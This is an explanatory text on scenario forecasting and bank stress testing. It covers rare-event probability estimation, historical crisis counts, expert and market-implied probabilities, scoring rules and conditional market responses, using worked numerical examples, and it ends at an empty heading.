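# Forecasting markets under rare shocks with scenarios, and checking whether the scenarios are sound

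## What a scenario forecast claims, and why rare events are hard to check

A scenario forecast describes what would happen to prices, credit losses and bank capital if a particular rare event occurred, such as a war that closes a shipping strait or a collapse in property prices. Banks use these forecasts to decide how much risk to carry. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, use them to judge whether a bank could survive a crisis and keep lending. Because these events have happened rarely or never, scenario forecasts lack the long record of correct predictions that gives people reason to trust weather forecasts.

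The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a typical scenario, in which geopolitical tensions escalate and world trade fragments. Oil prices more than double, gas prices rise by over 300%, and UK inflation reaches 10%. The central bank raises its policy rate to 8%. Share prices fall 48% in the UK and 57% in the US, UK house prices fall 28%, and UK unemployment peaks at 8.5%. The Bank and the largest UK lenders then estimated how this would affect the lenders. According to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025), their combined capital would fall from 14.5% of their risk-weighted assets to a low of 11%, and none would need to strengthen its capital position.

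That account runs together three claims, and the rest of this subject depends on keeping them apart:

- **The trigger.** Some event starts the scenario, here the escalation of tensions, and it has some probability of happening.
- **The market response.** Once the trigger has happened, prices, interest rates and credit spreads move by certain amounts.
- **The loss.** Given those moves, a portfolio or a bank loses a certain sum.

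Evidence for one claim is mostly useless for the others. Counts of past wars, expert judgement and betting odds help estimate how likely the trigger is. Past market moves and economic models help estimate the response. To estimate the loss, an analyst needs the bank's own records of who has borrowed, against what collateral and on what terms.

The probabilities of the steps in a scenario also multiply. Suppose the trigger has a 2% chance of happening this year. If it does, markets have a 30% chance of moving as badly as the scenario specifies, and if they do, the bank has a 50% chance of losing at least the calculated amount. The chance of the whole chain is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3%. The Bank of England does not give a probability for its trigger. It describes the scenario as "severe but plausible" and says it is not a forecast, so it is estimating only the losses that would follow if the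 scenario happened.

Events in the Persian Gulf have since shown that a forecast of a shock can be right while a forecast of the market's response is wrong. *Middle East geopolitical risk modestly affects inflation and inflation expectations* (Spellman and Zhou, Dallas Fed, summer 2025) examined a scenario in which the Strait of Hormuz closed, halting about 20% of global oil supply flows. It cited the betting site Polymarket, where traders put the chance of a closure during 2025 at 14%, down from 60% at the height of that June's fighting between Israel and Iran. In the scenario, US crude oil peaked at $100 a barrel and then eased. The strait was still open at the end of 2025, but it closed after war broke out on 28 February 2026. On 30 April, Brent crude, the international benchmark, briefly passed $126, and the S&P 500 index of US shares closed at an all-time high (The Philadelphia Inquirer,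 *U.S. stocks rally to the finish of their best month since 2020*, 2026). An investor who had foreseen the war and bet against US shares because of it would have had a loss at that point.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in shares to strong US company earnings and hopes of better news from the region. Even after an event is over, it is hard to tell what the trigger did, because market movements also reflect everything else going on at the time.

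### Point forecasts, value-at-risk and scenarios

A point forecast is a single best guess, such as an average oil price for next year. A scenario describes a path that would follow if a chosen event occurred, however unlikely the event. In March 2026 the European Central Bank published both. Its staff conditioned the baseline, their central forecast, on energy futures prices (ECB, 2026). The two scenarios put Brent at $119 if the war disrupted 40% of the oil and gas flows through Hormuz, and at $145 if it disrupted 60% and damaged infrastructure (investingLive, *ECB scenarios highlight a disasterous inflation scenario*, 2026). The bank's governing council meant the scenarios as illustrative tools, not as rival forecasts, according to Debrecen Sun's *Summary of the ECB Governing Council Monetary Policy Meeting (18–19 March 2026)* (2026).

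Point forecasts and scenario forecasts are less distinct than they look, because a point forecast also rests on assumptions. Tristan Abbey, head of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), said in April 2026 that his staff could not run their oil model without first assuming how long the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed. Nobody had seen it reopen before. Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions* reports that Brent later fell as low as $69 on 2 July, after the US and Iran signed a memorandum. After renewed attacks on tankers, it averaged $124 in October, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). A scenario with one peak and a smooth decline would have missed most of that path, even if it had the trigger and the first price jump about right.

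Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a portfolio's one-year value-at-risk at 99% is £100 million, there is one chance in a hundred of losing more than that within the year. Berkowitz (1999) describes the usual calculation in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*. The modeller assigns a probability distribution to the risk factors, which are the market and economic variables that change the portfolio's value, such as share indices, interest rates and exchange rates. A computer draws thousands of sets of factor moves from that distribution, uses pricing rules to convert each set into a gain or loss, and sorts the results. Value-at-risk is one percentile of the sorted list.

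So value-at-risk attaches a probability to a £100 million loss but doesn't identify the event that would cause it. It also doesn't show whether losses in the tail, the rare and extreme end of the distribution, stop at £110 million or reach £900 million. A stress test, which calculates what a scenario would do to a portfolio or a bank, gives the event and the size of the loss but usually not the probability.

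The result of a stress test is frequently not the average loss to expect if the scenario happens, although people often read it that way. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026) explain in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* that the analyst moves a few risk factors and holds the others fixed, whereas in real markets they move together. If a fund has £100 million in shares and £100 million in corporate bonds, a scenario in which shares fall 20% shows a loss of £20 million when bond prices are held fixed. If bonds tend to lose 5% in such a market, the expected loss is £25 million, and the actual loss could be higher or lower. Options add to the error because their value does not change in proportion to the market.

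### From a scenario to a bank's capital

For banks the loss usually ends up as a change in the CET1 ratio (CET1 stands for common equity tier 1). This is the bank's highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets. The weights scale each asset by how risky regulators take it to be. Here is an invented bank with simplified weights:

| Asset | Amount (£bn) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (£bn) |
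|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

Depositors and other creditors fund £91.3 billion of this, and shareholders fund the remaining £8.7 billion. The CET1 ratio is 8.7 / 60, or 14.5%, the same as the UK banks' starting point in 2025.

Suppose a scenario costs the bank 1% of its mortgages (£0.4 billion) and 6% of its business loans (£2.4 billion), while ordinary business still earns £0.7 billion. Leaving out tax and dividends, capital falls by £2.1 billion to £6.6 billion and the ratio falls to 11%. If the bank loses 8% of its business loans instead of 6%, the ratio falls to 9.7%, even though the war and the market moves are the same. If losses stay at the original level but the surviving borrowers look riskier, so that risk-weighted assets grow from £60 billion to £66 billion,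 the ratio falls to 10%.

Severity is how bad a scenario is, measured against history or a forecast distribution. Plausibility is how likely it is under a stated model or body of evidence. To set severity, the Bank of England starts with the first percentile of past changes in each main economic variable across advanced economies, then compares the result with the 2008 financial crisis and adjusts it by judgement. Even if every variable is at its first percentile, the probability of the whole scenario depends on how the variables move together in a crisis. For three variables, it would be one in a million if they moved independently and one in a hundred if they always moved in lockstep. The actual probability is hard to estimate because there is little data on crises.

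### How little fifty quiet years prove

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of seeing no event in *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves standing at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%. For fifty years:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty years without an event are compatible with an annual probability of about 6%, or one year in seventeen, but also with one year in ten thousand. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 years without an event.

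An event with a 1% annual probability has close to a 10% chance of occurring within a decade (1 − 0.99^10). Over fifty years the chance is about 40%, so most fifty-year records would not contain it. Even when a fifty-year record contains one event, the annual probability remains very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 10.6%, so the upper end is about two hundred times the lower.

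The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz was the first ever, as Kilian, Plante and Richter point out in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*. At the end of 2025, an analyst with fifty years of records therefore had no closures to count and an upper limit near 6% on the annual probability. The closure two months later did not refute that limit, Polymarket's 14% for 2025, or a guess of 1%. The limit also assumed a constant probability, which was doubtful because the betting odds had gone from about 14% to 60% and back within weeks.

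There are also few past cases from which to forecast the market response. Kilian and colleagues list four earlier geopolitical oil shocks, in 1973, 1979, 1980 and 1990. Even if a fifth came from the same distribution, it would have a one-in-five chance of being worse than all four, because each of the five would be equally likely to be the worst. But the fifth was of a different size, since the earlier shocks removed between about 4% and a little over 6% of world oil supply, and a full closure of the strait removes close to 20%.

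The US economy had also changed. In later work, Kilian, Plante and Richter estimated that the 2026 disruption cut US growth by only one-twentieth as much as it would have in 1980. Axios' *Why the Iran oil shock hasn't walloped U.S. growth* (2026) reports the estimates as 5.6 percentage points for 1980 and 0.3 for 2026, with 1.7 for the rest of the world. In March the same three economists had suggested that the US would suffer about as much as the world as a whole. Older data add observations, but they come from an economy that burned more oil for each dollar of output and imported much more of it.

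Ordinary days provide more evidence for checking forecasts. Cai and colleagues observe that some scenario, usually a mild one, comes true every day, so a bank could rerun yesterday's calculation with the market moves that occurred and compare the predicted gain or loss with the real one. They add that this is not standard practice. It would be a fair check on the pricing rules and on how factors move together in normal markets, but it would not show whether either holds up in a crash.

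### From trading desks to public bank tests

Stress tests developed on trading desks in the 1990s as a supplement to value-at-risk. Desks holding options wanted to know how a very large market move would affect them, since a position that looks safe against small moves can behave quite differently in large ones. A 1996 amendment to the Basel accord, the international agreement on bank capital, covered stress tests in two pages. It required banks to identify plausible stress scenarios but was vague about how to do so. Risk managers picked events by judgement, shocked the few factors they thought mattered, and commonly left the rest unchanged.

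Berkowitz, then at the Federal Reserve Board, objected that this left a bank with two forecasts, one from its everyday model and one from its stress tests, and no way to combine them. A scenario might bankrupt the firm but still be too unlikely to matter. He proposed giving every scenario a probability, subjective if necessary, and including the scenario in the everyday model. The simulation then draws risk factors from the usual distribution with probability 1 − α and from the crisis distribution with probability α.

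Suppose the portfolio with a 1% chance of losing more than £100 million in a year also faces a possible crisis that would cost it £300 million. If α, the chance of that crisis in a year, is 2%, the chance of losing more than £100 million becomes 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or just under 3%. If α is 0.01%, the chance stays close to 1%. The result depends heavily on α, which is poorly known. By the rule of three, fifty years without such a crisis are consistent with an α of up to about 6%, which would put the chance of the loss near 7%.

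Berkowitz conceded that the probabilities might be subjective but thought that writing them down was a useful discipline. That seems right, since a manager who acts on a scenario, or ignores it, has already taken some view of its odds. He also argued that the combined model could be backtested, by comparing its past forecasts with what then happened. This argument is weaker, because at α = 2% the crisis part of the model applies only about once in fifty years, so for decades a backtest would test little except the everyday part.

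Economists meanwhile extended stress testing from single portfolios to whole banking systems. *Stress-testing financial systems* (Sorge, 2004) reviewed that work and warned that horizons were short and that statistical relationships might not stay stable under stress. The stress tests of those years did little to prepare anyone for the 2008 financial crisis.

Stress testing became a public institution with the US exercise of early 2009, in the middle of the crisis. Supervisors tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies against a baseline and a "more adverse" two-year scenario, then broke with normal practice by publishing results for each firm. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) estimates losses of about $600 billion under the more adverse scenario. The projected two-year loss rate on loans, 9.1%, was higher than any in a record going back to the early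 1920s, so the loss estimate, as well as the choice of scenario, went beyond historical experience.

The 19 firms began with $412.5 billion of common equity capital, the forerunner of CET1, against $7,814.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 5.3%. The target was for each firm to end 2010 above 4% even in the worse scenario. Ten firms fell short, by $185 billion in total. By the time the results came out, asset sales, restructured capital and better-than-assumed earnings had reduced that to $75 billion. The other nine firms needed no more capital, but one bank's surplus does not cover another's shortfall, so an industry average could not have shown how much capital was needed.

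The supervisors said their estimates were "not forecasts or expected outcomes". Investors and banks could still act on them, because each of the ten weak firms now had a definite sum to raise. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that these firms had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November, and credited the published results with helping to restore public confidence. Supervisors in the US, the UK and the euro area have run such tests regularly since.

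## Choosing the events and estimating how likely they are

A team that begins by asking what could go wrong in the world tends to list whatever is in the news. It does better to begin with the bank's own books. *Identifying Vulnerabilities*, a guide to stress tests of whole banking systems, makes finding the weak points the first stage, because nobody can realistically stress every risk factor. For a single bank the work goes like this:

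1. List the exposures: the loans, securities and sources of funding that could cost the bank a lot, with the amounts.
2. For each exposure, list events that would hit it.
3. Where several events would act through the same channel, write one scenario for the group and give it the group's combined probability.

The invented bank from the previous section has £40 billion of mortgages and £40 billion of business loans. Of the business loans, £15 billion went to owners of offices and shops and £8 billion to airlines, hauliers and chemical makers. A fifth of the bank's funding comes from company deposits too large for deposit insurance to cover.

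| Exposure | Events that would hit it | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Deep recession; sharp rise in interest rates | Borrowers cannot pay |
| Office and shop loans | Collapse in demand for offices; sharp rise in interest rates | Collateral loses value |
| Loans to heavy fuel users | War that closes a shipping strait; producers' embargo; attack on a pipeline | Fuel costs jump |
| Uninsured deposits | Failure of a similar bank; cyberattack that shuts online banking for days | Depositors leave |

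A war, an embargo and a pipeline attack would all affect this bank by raising fuel prices, so one scenario can represent all three. Its probability should be roughly the sum of theirs. If the three probabilities are 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% a year, the chance of a fuel shock is close to 2%. A bank that drops the embargo and the attack as duplicates and counts only the war's 1% would underestimate that chance by about half.

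A lender can also merge too many scenarios. A recession and a burst of inflation both hurt mortgage borrowers, but the central bank would probably cut interest rates in a recession and raise them to fight inflation. The lender's government bonds would gain value in the first case and lose value in the second, so it should keep both scenarios.

Suppose the finished list has twelve triggers, each a 1-in-100-year event that looks remote enough to ignore. If they are independent, the chance of at least one occurring in a given year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Over six years it passes 50%. If no two could happen in the same year, the annual chance would be 12%. It would be much lower than 11% only if the triggers tended to occur together, in which case the bank would face several at once.

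### Replays, invented events and event trees

A historical replay applies the market moves of a past crisis, such as 2008, to today's portfolio. Those moves happened together, so nobody has to guess how shares, credit spreads and currencies would combine, and a board cannot easily dismiss the result as unrealistic. But a replay cannot test a shock worse than any in the past. A bank that replayed the worst oil shock before 2026 would have tested only about a third of the supply loss from a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

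With an invented event, the team can target the bank's actual exposures, including ones that did not exist in the last crisis. But it has to specify every market move itself, and it may be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to stop at an event that the bank survives. It is sensible to also replay a past crisis and ask for a reason wherever the invented event is milder.

An event tree starts with a trigger and splits wherever more than one outcome is possible, with a probability on each branch. Suppose a large bank has a 1% chance of failing this year. If it fails, there is an 80% chance that the authorities arrange a takeover within days. The chance that depositors then run on other banks is 10% after a takeover and 50% without one.

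| Takeover? | Run on other banks? | Calculation | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1% × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72% |
| Yes | Yes | 1% × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08% |
| No | No | 1% × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10% |
| No | Yes | 1% × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10% |

The probabilities of the four paths add up to the trigger's 1%, which is a check on the arithmetic. The chance of a wider run is 0.18%, and almost half of it comes from cases in which the takeover went through. Someone writing a single story would probably have focused on the failed rescue and missed those cases. The weakness of a tree is that its branch probabilities are usually estimated from a few past cases, and it contains only the branches that somebody thought of. An "anything else" branch at each split leaves some room for outcomes that nobody thought of.

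### Counting past events across countries

If a trigger has happened often enough somewhere, it is natural to start by counting past cases. One country's fifty-year record provides very little information, so analysts pool records across countries. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, record 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025. They define a crisis as serious distress in the banking system, such as runs or large losses, together with heavy government intervention, which normally means at least three of six measures that include nationalisations, guarantees and deposit freezes. They also list some borderline cases.

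One possible trigger is a banking crisis in a rich country. The database has 23 such crises over 56 years in 23 countries: the fifteen that were in the EU before 2004, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Over those 1,288 country-years, the rate was 1.8% per country per year. If the crises were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 2.7%.

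The 23 events were far from independent, since 17 of them began in 2007 or 2008. The rest were in Spain in 1977, the US in 1988, Finland, Norway and Sweden in 1991, and Japan in 1997. They are better described as five waves, which struck 1, 1, 3, 1 and 17 countries, in order.

A rough correction uses the variance of the crisis count. When events are rare and independent, this variance is about equal to the count itself, here 23. When they arrive in waves, it is about the sum of the squared wave sizes, which is 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 289 = 301. That is 13 times as large, so the 1,288 country-years carry about as much information as 98 independent ones, and the 23 crises about as much as two. The estimate is still 1.8%, but the interval now runs from roughly 0.2% to 7%. Pooling 23 countries has narrowed the interval surprisingly little, given that a single country with one event in fifty years gave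 a range of 0.05% to 10.6%.

The waves also matter to any bank that lends in several countries. Crises started in only six of the 56 years, but in 2008 they started in fifteen of the 23 countries. If each country had an independent 1.8% chance of a crisis each year, at least one crisis would start in about a third of all years.

The count also depends on definitions. Without the four borderline cases, the rate falls to 1.5%. Chaudron and de Haan (2013), in *Identifying and Dating Systemic Banking Crises*, compared three databases and found large discrepancies over which crises had occurred and when, though they judged Laeven and Valencia's the most accurate. The wording of the trigger also has to match what the database counts. Credit Suisse held 14% of Swiss banking assets when it failed in 2023, yet Laeven and Valencia leave the episode out, partly because emergency lending reached 4.5%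 of the banking system's liabilities, below their 5% threshold. For a scenario that begins with the failure of one large bank, 1.8% may well be too low.

None of the 23 countries has had a crisis since 2008, which Laeven and Valencia attribute partly to tougher regulation. An analyst who agrees might lower the 1.8% slightly, but the data cannot show by how much.

### Asking experts

Some triggers, such as a cyberattack that stops a country's payment system for a week, have no useful historical record from which to estimate a frequency. Forecasters then have to rely on expert judgement, and a group needs a procedure to keep the most senior person's estimate from winning by default. The organiser includes a date and a threshold in each question so that an outsider could later tell whether the event happened. The experts write down their probabilities privately, compare their reasons and revise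 privately, and the organiser takes the median.

There is fairly good evidence for using the median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well, but individually they did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

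So over a short period, forecasters who ignore rare events look skilled. But ignoring them can also fail. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists gave them 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on three other AI tests, so they seem more likely to have misjudged a single trend than to have been unlucky.

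The format of the question can also change people's estimates. An institute employee, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that staff were surprised by how much the public's answers changed when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts. It takes almost no extra effort to ask for both formats and have people reconcile their answers (0.5% is the same as 1 in 200).

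### What prices and surveys reveal

A put option pays its holder if a share index falls below a set level. An analyst can use the prices of puts at different levels to work out what investors would pay today for £1 that arrives only if shares have fallen by, say, 15% in six months. A price of 6p, ignoring interest, does not necessarily mean that the probability is 6%.

But the buyer is also buying insurance. A pound is worth more after a crash, when people have lost money and perhaps their jobs, so they will pay more than the fair odds for it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016) describes the resulting difficulty of separating probabilities from attitudes to risk. Let *q* be the probability implied by the price, *p* the real one, and *k* the value investors put on a pound in a crash compared with a pound at other times. Then:

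*p* / (1 − *p*) = (1/*k*) × *q* / (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 6%, the real probability is 6% if *k* is 1, about 3.1% if *k* is 2, and about 2.1% if *k* is 3. Nobody can observe *k* directly. It probably rises when investors are frightened, so a jump in option prices may reflect fear more than a rise in the real probability.

Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024), in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, deal with this by assuming a particular attitude to risk. They estimate the average chance of a fall of at least 15% within six months at 6.2%, close to how often such falls have happened since 1926. This supports the average, but the estimate for any given day could still be wrong.

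An index option covers a fall from any cause, so its price can set a ceiling on the probability of a particular war or default but cannot give the probability itself. If a team is certain that a war would take 15% off share prices within the six months, it cannot consistently give the war a probability above 6.2%, the probability of the fall. If it thinks the war has only a 50% chance of causing that fall, the ceiling is 12.4%.

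Investors who are asked to state a probability give much higher numbers. Since 1989, Shiller's surveys have asked them how likely a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 is within six months. The average answer in Goetzmann and colleagues' sample is 19.3%, and NBER's *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead* gives a median of 10% for the surveys up to 2015. The historical frequency is 1.7%, even over a period that runs from one crash to just after the other. This estimate rests on only two crashes, but the top of its 95% interval is still only about 6%. Removing words such as "catastrophic" from the question did not significantly change the answers. News of a nearby earthquake or a big lottery win did shift them, up or down depending on the emotion it aroused.

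People betting real money make a similar error. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied more than 46,000 contracts on the US exchange Kalshi, each of which pays $1 if an event happens. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. So an event priced at 5 cents probably has a chance well below 5%, and the same doubt applies to the odds on a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The size of the correction is less certain for a trigger a year away, because the study used prices from the last ten days of trading.

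### The pull of a good story

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The tendency for a detailed story to seem more likely than the broader event that contains it is called the conjunction effect.

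Scenario writers have difficulty resisting it because they need detail. They can't calculate a loss from a description as vague as "something goes wrong in the Gulf", but each detail that makes the story easier to picture also makes it less likely.

One defence is to have people who have not seen the story estimate the probability of the broad event first, then multiply it by the probability of each added detail given the ones before. Suppose they give a doubling of the oil price within a year a 3% chance, and think that a war would be the cause in 60% of such cases and would close a strait in half of those. The full story then has a probability of 3% × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.9%. If the writers had put it at 2%, they need to say which of the three numbers they dispute. Another check is to remove one detail at a time and estimate again. If the estimate doesn't rise, it probably reflected how vivid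 the story was.

A board might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the scenario as too unlikely because its probability is only 0.9%. But a doubled oil price would hurt the airlines and hauliers on its loan book whatever the cause, so the relevant figure for those loans is 3%.

### Scoring many rare events together

An analyst needs a long list of outcomes and the right score to tell whether 1% was a good estimate. The Brier penalty for one yes-or-no forecast is (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Both are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) notes that the log score has the special advantage of giving the same total whether one scores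 independent events separately or together.

Here are the total penalties for three forecasters who cover twelve triggers for ten years, or 120 trigger-years. Lower is better.

| Forecast for each trigger-year | Log, no event | Log, one event | Brier, one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 7.03 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 1.21 | 5.80 | 0.992 |
| 5% | 6.16 | 9.10 | 1.200 |

If 1% is correct, there is still a 30% chance of a decade with no event, and the forecaster who said 0.1% would then score better. If one event occurs, the 1% forecaster scores better, but only very slightly on the Brier score. The log-score gap of 1.23 means that the outcome was e^1.23, or about 3.4, times as likely under the 1% forecast as under the 0.1% forecast, which is weak evidence for 1%.

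Averaging scores across rare and common events hides even more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier penalty of 0.125, while one who knows only the base rates gets 0.149. Scoring the rare events separately is better.

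*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any outcomes, whether the expected amount of data will be enough to tell the forecasts apart. Its simulations for events with a 1-in-1,000 chance use between 2,000 and 20,000 forecasts. If each of the twelve triggers has a 1% chance per year, it takes about 210 trigger-years on average, or some 18 calendar years, before the outcomes are twenty times as likely under 1% as under 0.1%. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 960 trigger-years, or 80 calendar years. A team that wants an answer sooner has to add hundreds of unrelated rare questions, about elections, defaults or earthquakes, and check how often the events it gives a 1% chance happen. Of 500 such events, about five should happen, and any number from one to ten would be unremarkable.

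Clerical errors matter when events are this rare. If one event in 1,000 happens and the record-keeper wrongly marks another as having happened, half the recorded events are mistakes.

Pay can distort forecasts as well. A bonus for passing a threshold rewards gambling, even when the underlying score is proper. For events such as earthquakes, MacKay describes a proper score that pays 1 − *q* in every period, where *q* is the forecast probability, and adds the logarithm of *q* if the event occurs. A forecaster who raises the estimate from one in a million to one in ten gives up a tenth of the normal payment, but reduces the penalty if the earthquake comes from 13.8 to 2.3.

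The last error comes from scoring questions as soon as they settle. An event can happen on any day, but a question can only settle as a non-event once its deadline has passed. Suppose a team correctly gives 10% to each of 1,000 events, of which 100 have a one-year deadline and 900 a ten-year deadline. After a year, the short questions have produced about 10 events and 90 non-events. About 9 of the long questions have also settled, all because the event happened. A reviewer who scores every settled question finds 19 events in 109 and concludes that the team's 10% should have been 17%. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the same effect in a simulation of 100,000 events with a perfect forecaster, whose probabilities look too low until every deadline has passed. The reviewer can avoid this error by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if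 the event happens earlier.

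## Working out how markets would move if the event happened

A scenario specifies only a few of the variables that affect a portfolio. An analyst can hold the others fixed, as is common in stress tests, or set each to its conditional mean, which is its average value given the moves the scenario specifies. The most thorough method uses the full conditional distribution. The analyst lets the other variables vary around their conditional means, calculates the portfolio's loss in each case, and weights the losses by their probabilities.

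Cai and colleagues compare the three in an example small enough to work by hand. A share index stands at 5,000 and depends on the oil price, the ten-year US interest rate and the credit spread, the extra yield investors demand on risky company bonds. The index's sensitivity is −0.20 to oil, −0.15 to the interest rate and −0.30 to the credit spread, so a 10% rise in oil lowers it by about 2%. The rest of its movement is random noise with a volatility of 18% a year.

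The portfolio is a single call option that the bank has sold. The buyer can buy the index at 5,250 in a month, so the bank loses money when the index rises. The option is worth $44.2 at the start. In the scenario, oil falls 20% in one day and the interest rate does not change.

| Treatment of the credit spread | Index after one day | Loss on the option |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | 5,204 | $69.6 |
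| Conditional mean | 5,168 | $53.0 |
| Full conditional distribution | varies around 5,168 | $56.1 on average |

With the credit spread fixed, cheaper oil raises the index by 0.20 × 20% = 4%. An option-pricing formula then gives the loss at the new index level.

### Correlation and convexity

To find the conditional mean, write the expected move in the credit spread as *a* times the oil move plus *b* times the interest-rate move. The right *a* and *b* leave an error that has no correlation with either oil or the interest rate. In the example, the annual variances are 0.09 for oil and 0.0001 for the interest rate, and their covariance is 0.0009. The credit spread has a covariance of −0.024 with oil and −0.0016 with the interest rate. That gives two equations:

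0.09*a* + 0.0009*b* = −0.024

0.0009*a* + 0.0001*b* = −0.0016

The second equation gives *b* = −16 − 9*a*. Substituting this into the first gives 0.0819*a* = −0.0096, so *a* is about −0.117 and *b* about −14.9. With oil down 20% and the interest rate unchanged, the expected credit move is −0.117 × −0.20 = 0.0234, so spreads widen by about 2.3%. Wider spreads lower the index by 0.30 × 2.3%, or 0.7%, so it rises by about 3.3% instead of 4%. The loss on the option falls from $69.6 to $53.0, and the $16.6 difference comes entirely from correlation.

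The index can still end the day above or below 5,168, because the credit spread may differ from its average and because of the noise. Together these give the index a standard deviation of about 1.33% over the day. The loss is $85.7 if the index ends 1.33% above 5,168 and $26.5 if it ends 1.33% below. The average of these two losses is $56.1, which is $3.1 more than the $53.0 loss at 5,168, because a call option gains value faster as the index rises. This effect is called convexity. A bank that had bought the option would have gained from it, and for a portfolio of ordinary shares it would be close to zero.

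The $56.1 figure is an average loss. Under the same assumptions, the loss has about a 30% chance of exceeding $69.6 and a 5% chance of exceeding $110. An analyst who has worked out the whole distribution should report more than the average, and Cai and colleagues recommend giving a prediction interval with each estimate.

Holding variables fixed produced the largest loss here, but it can understate losses in other scenarios. If oil is unchanged and the interest rate rises by 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points), the same option gains $3.0 with the credit spread fixed but loses $18.0 on average under the full distribution.

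Holding a variable fixed in a scenario also has a different effect from leaving it out. In this model, when oil falls 20%, the interest rate falls by 20 basis points on average. A scenario that keeps the rate unchanged therefore sets it higher than expected, and high rates tend to go with narrow credit spreads. If the analyst lets the rate fall by the expected 20 basis points, spreads widen by 5.3% instead of 2.3%, and the loss at the conditional means drops from $53.0 to $35.0. People who fill in a scenario table with zeros probably don't intend to assume a higher rate than expected.

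All of these numbers depend on the covariances, which are usually estimated from ordinary days. The correlation between oil and the credit spread is −0.2 in the example. If it were +0.2 on the day of the shock and everything else stayed the same, *a* would be 0.469, spreads would narrow by 9.4%, the index would rise by 7%, and the loss at the conditional mean would be about $154, almost three times as large. Either sign is believable. Spreads will probably widen if oil falls because a recession is starting, and narrow if it falls because a blocked strait has reopened. The full conditional distribution uses the same covariances, so it has the same problem.

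### Portfolios that look safe because of how the test works

A trader who knows which variables the risk managers will stress can take risk in the others. Cai and colleagues simulate this with a portfolio of the S&P 500 index and twelve options on it. The portfolio's value depends on the index and three factors that describe the volatility implied by option prices. The risk managers stress only the index and the first volatility factor. The trader knows about all four factors and wants to bet that the second volatility factor will rise.

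The trader uses a computer to find the holdings that gain most if the second volatility factor rises. The size of the positions is limited, and no entry in the risk managers' table may show a gain or loss above $3 on up to $100 of long positions. When the index rises by 1.5% and the first volatility factor falls sharply, the table shows a loss of $3.00, but the true average loss in the simulation is $20.47. The researchers also built a comparison portfolio with little exposure to any of the four factors. It stays within $3 in the table too, and its worst average loss is $6.43.

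The average loss shows up here because the hidden factor is correlated with the index, so a large move in the index changes the hidden factor's expected value. If the two were unrelated, the conditional mean would miss the bet as well. For example, if a position gains or loses $10 depending on something unrelated to any stressed variable, its loss is zero whether the other factors are held fixed or set to their conditional means, and the possible $10 loss appears only in the full distribution.

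Traders can build up risks that a bank's stress tests miss without anyone being dishonest. If the bank limits losses under a published list of stresses, positions exposed to risks outside the list will be the easiest to get approved. Risk managers can make this harder by sometimes stressing a factor that isn't on the list, but they have to know the factor exists.

### Scenarios that run over several quarters

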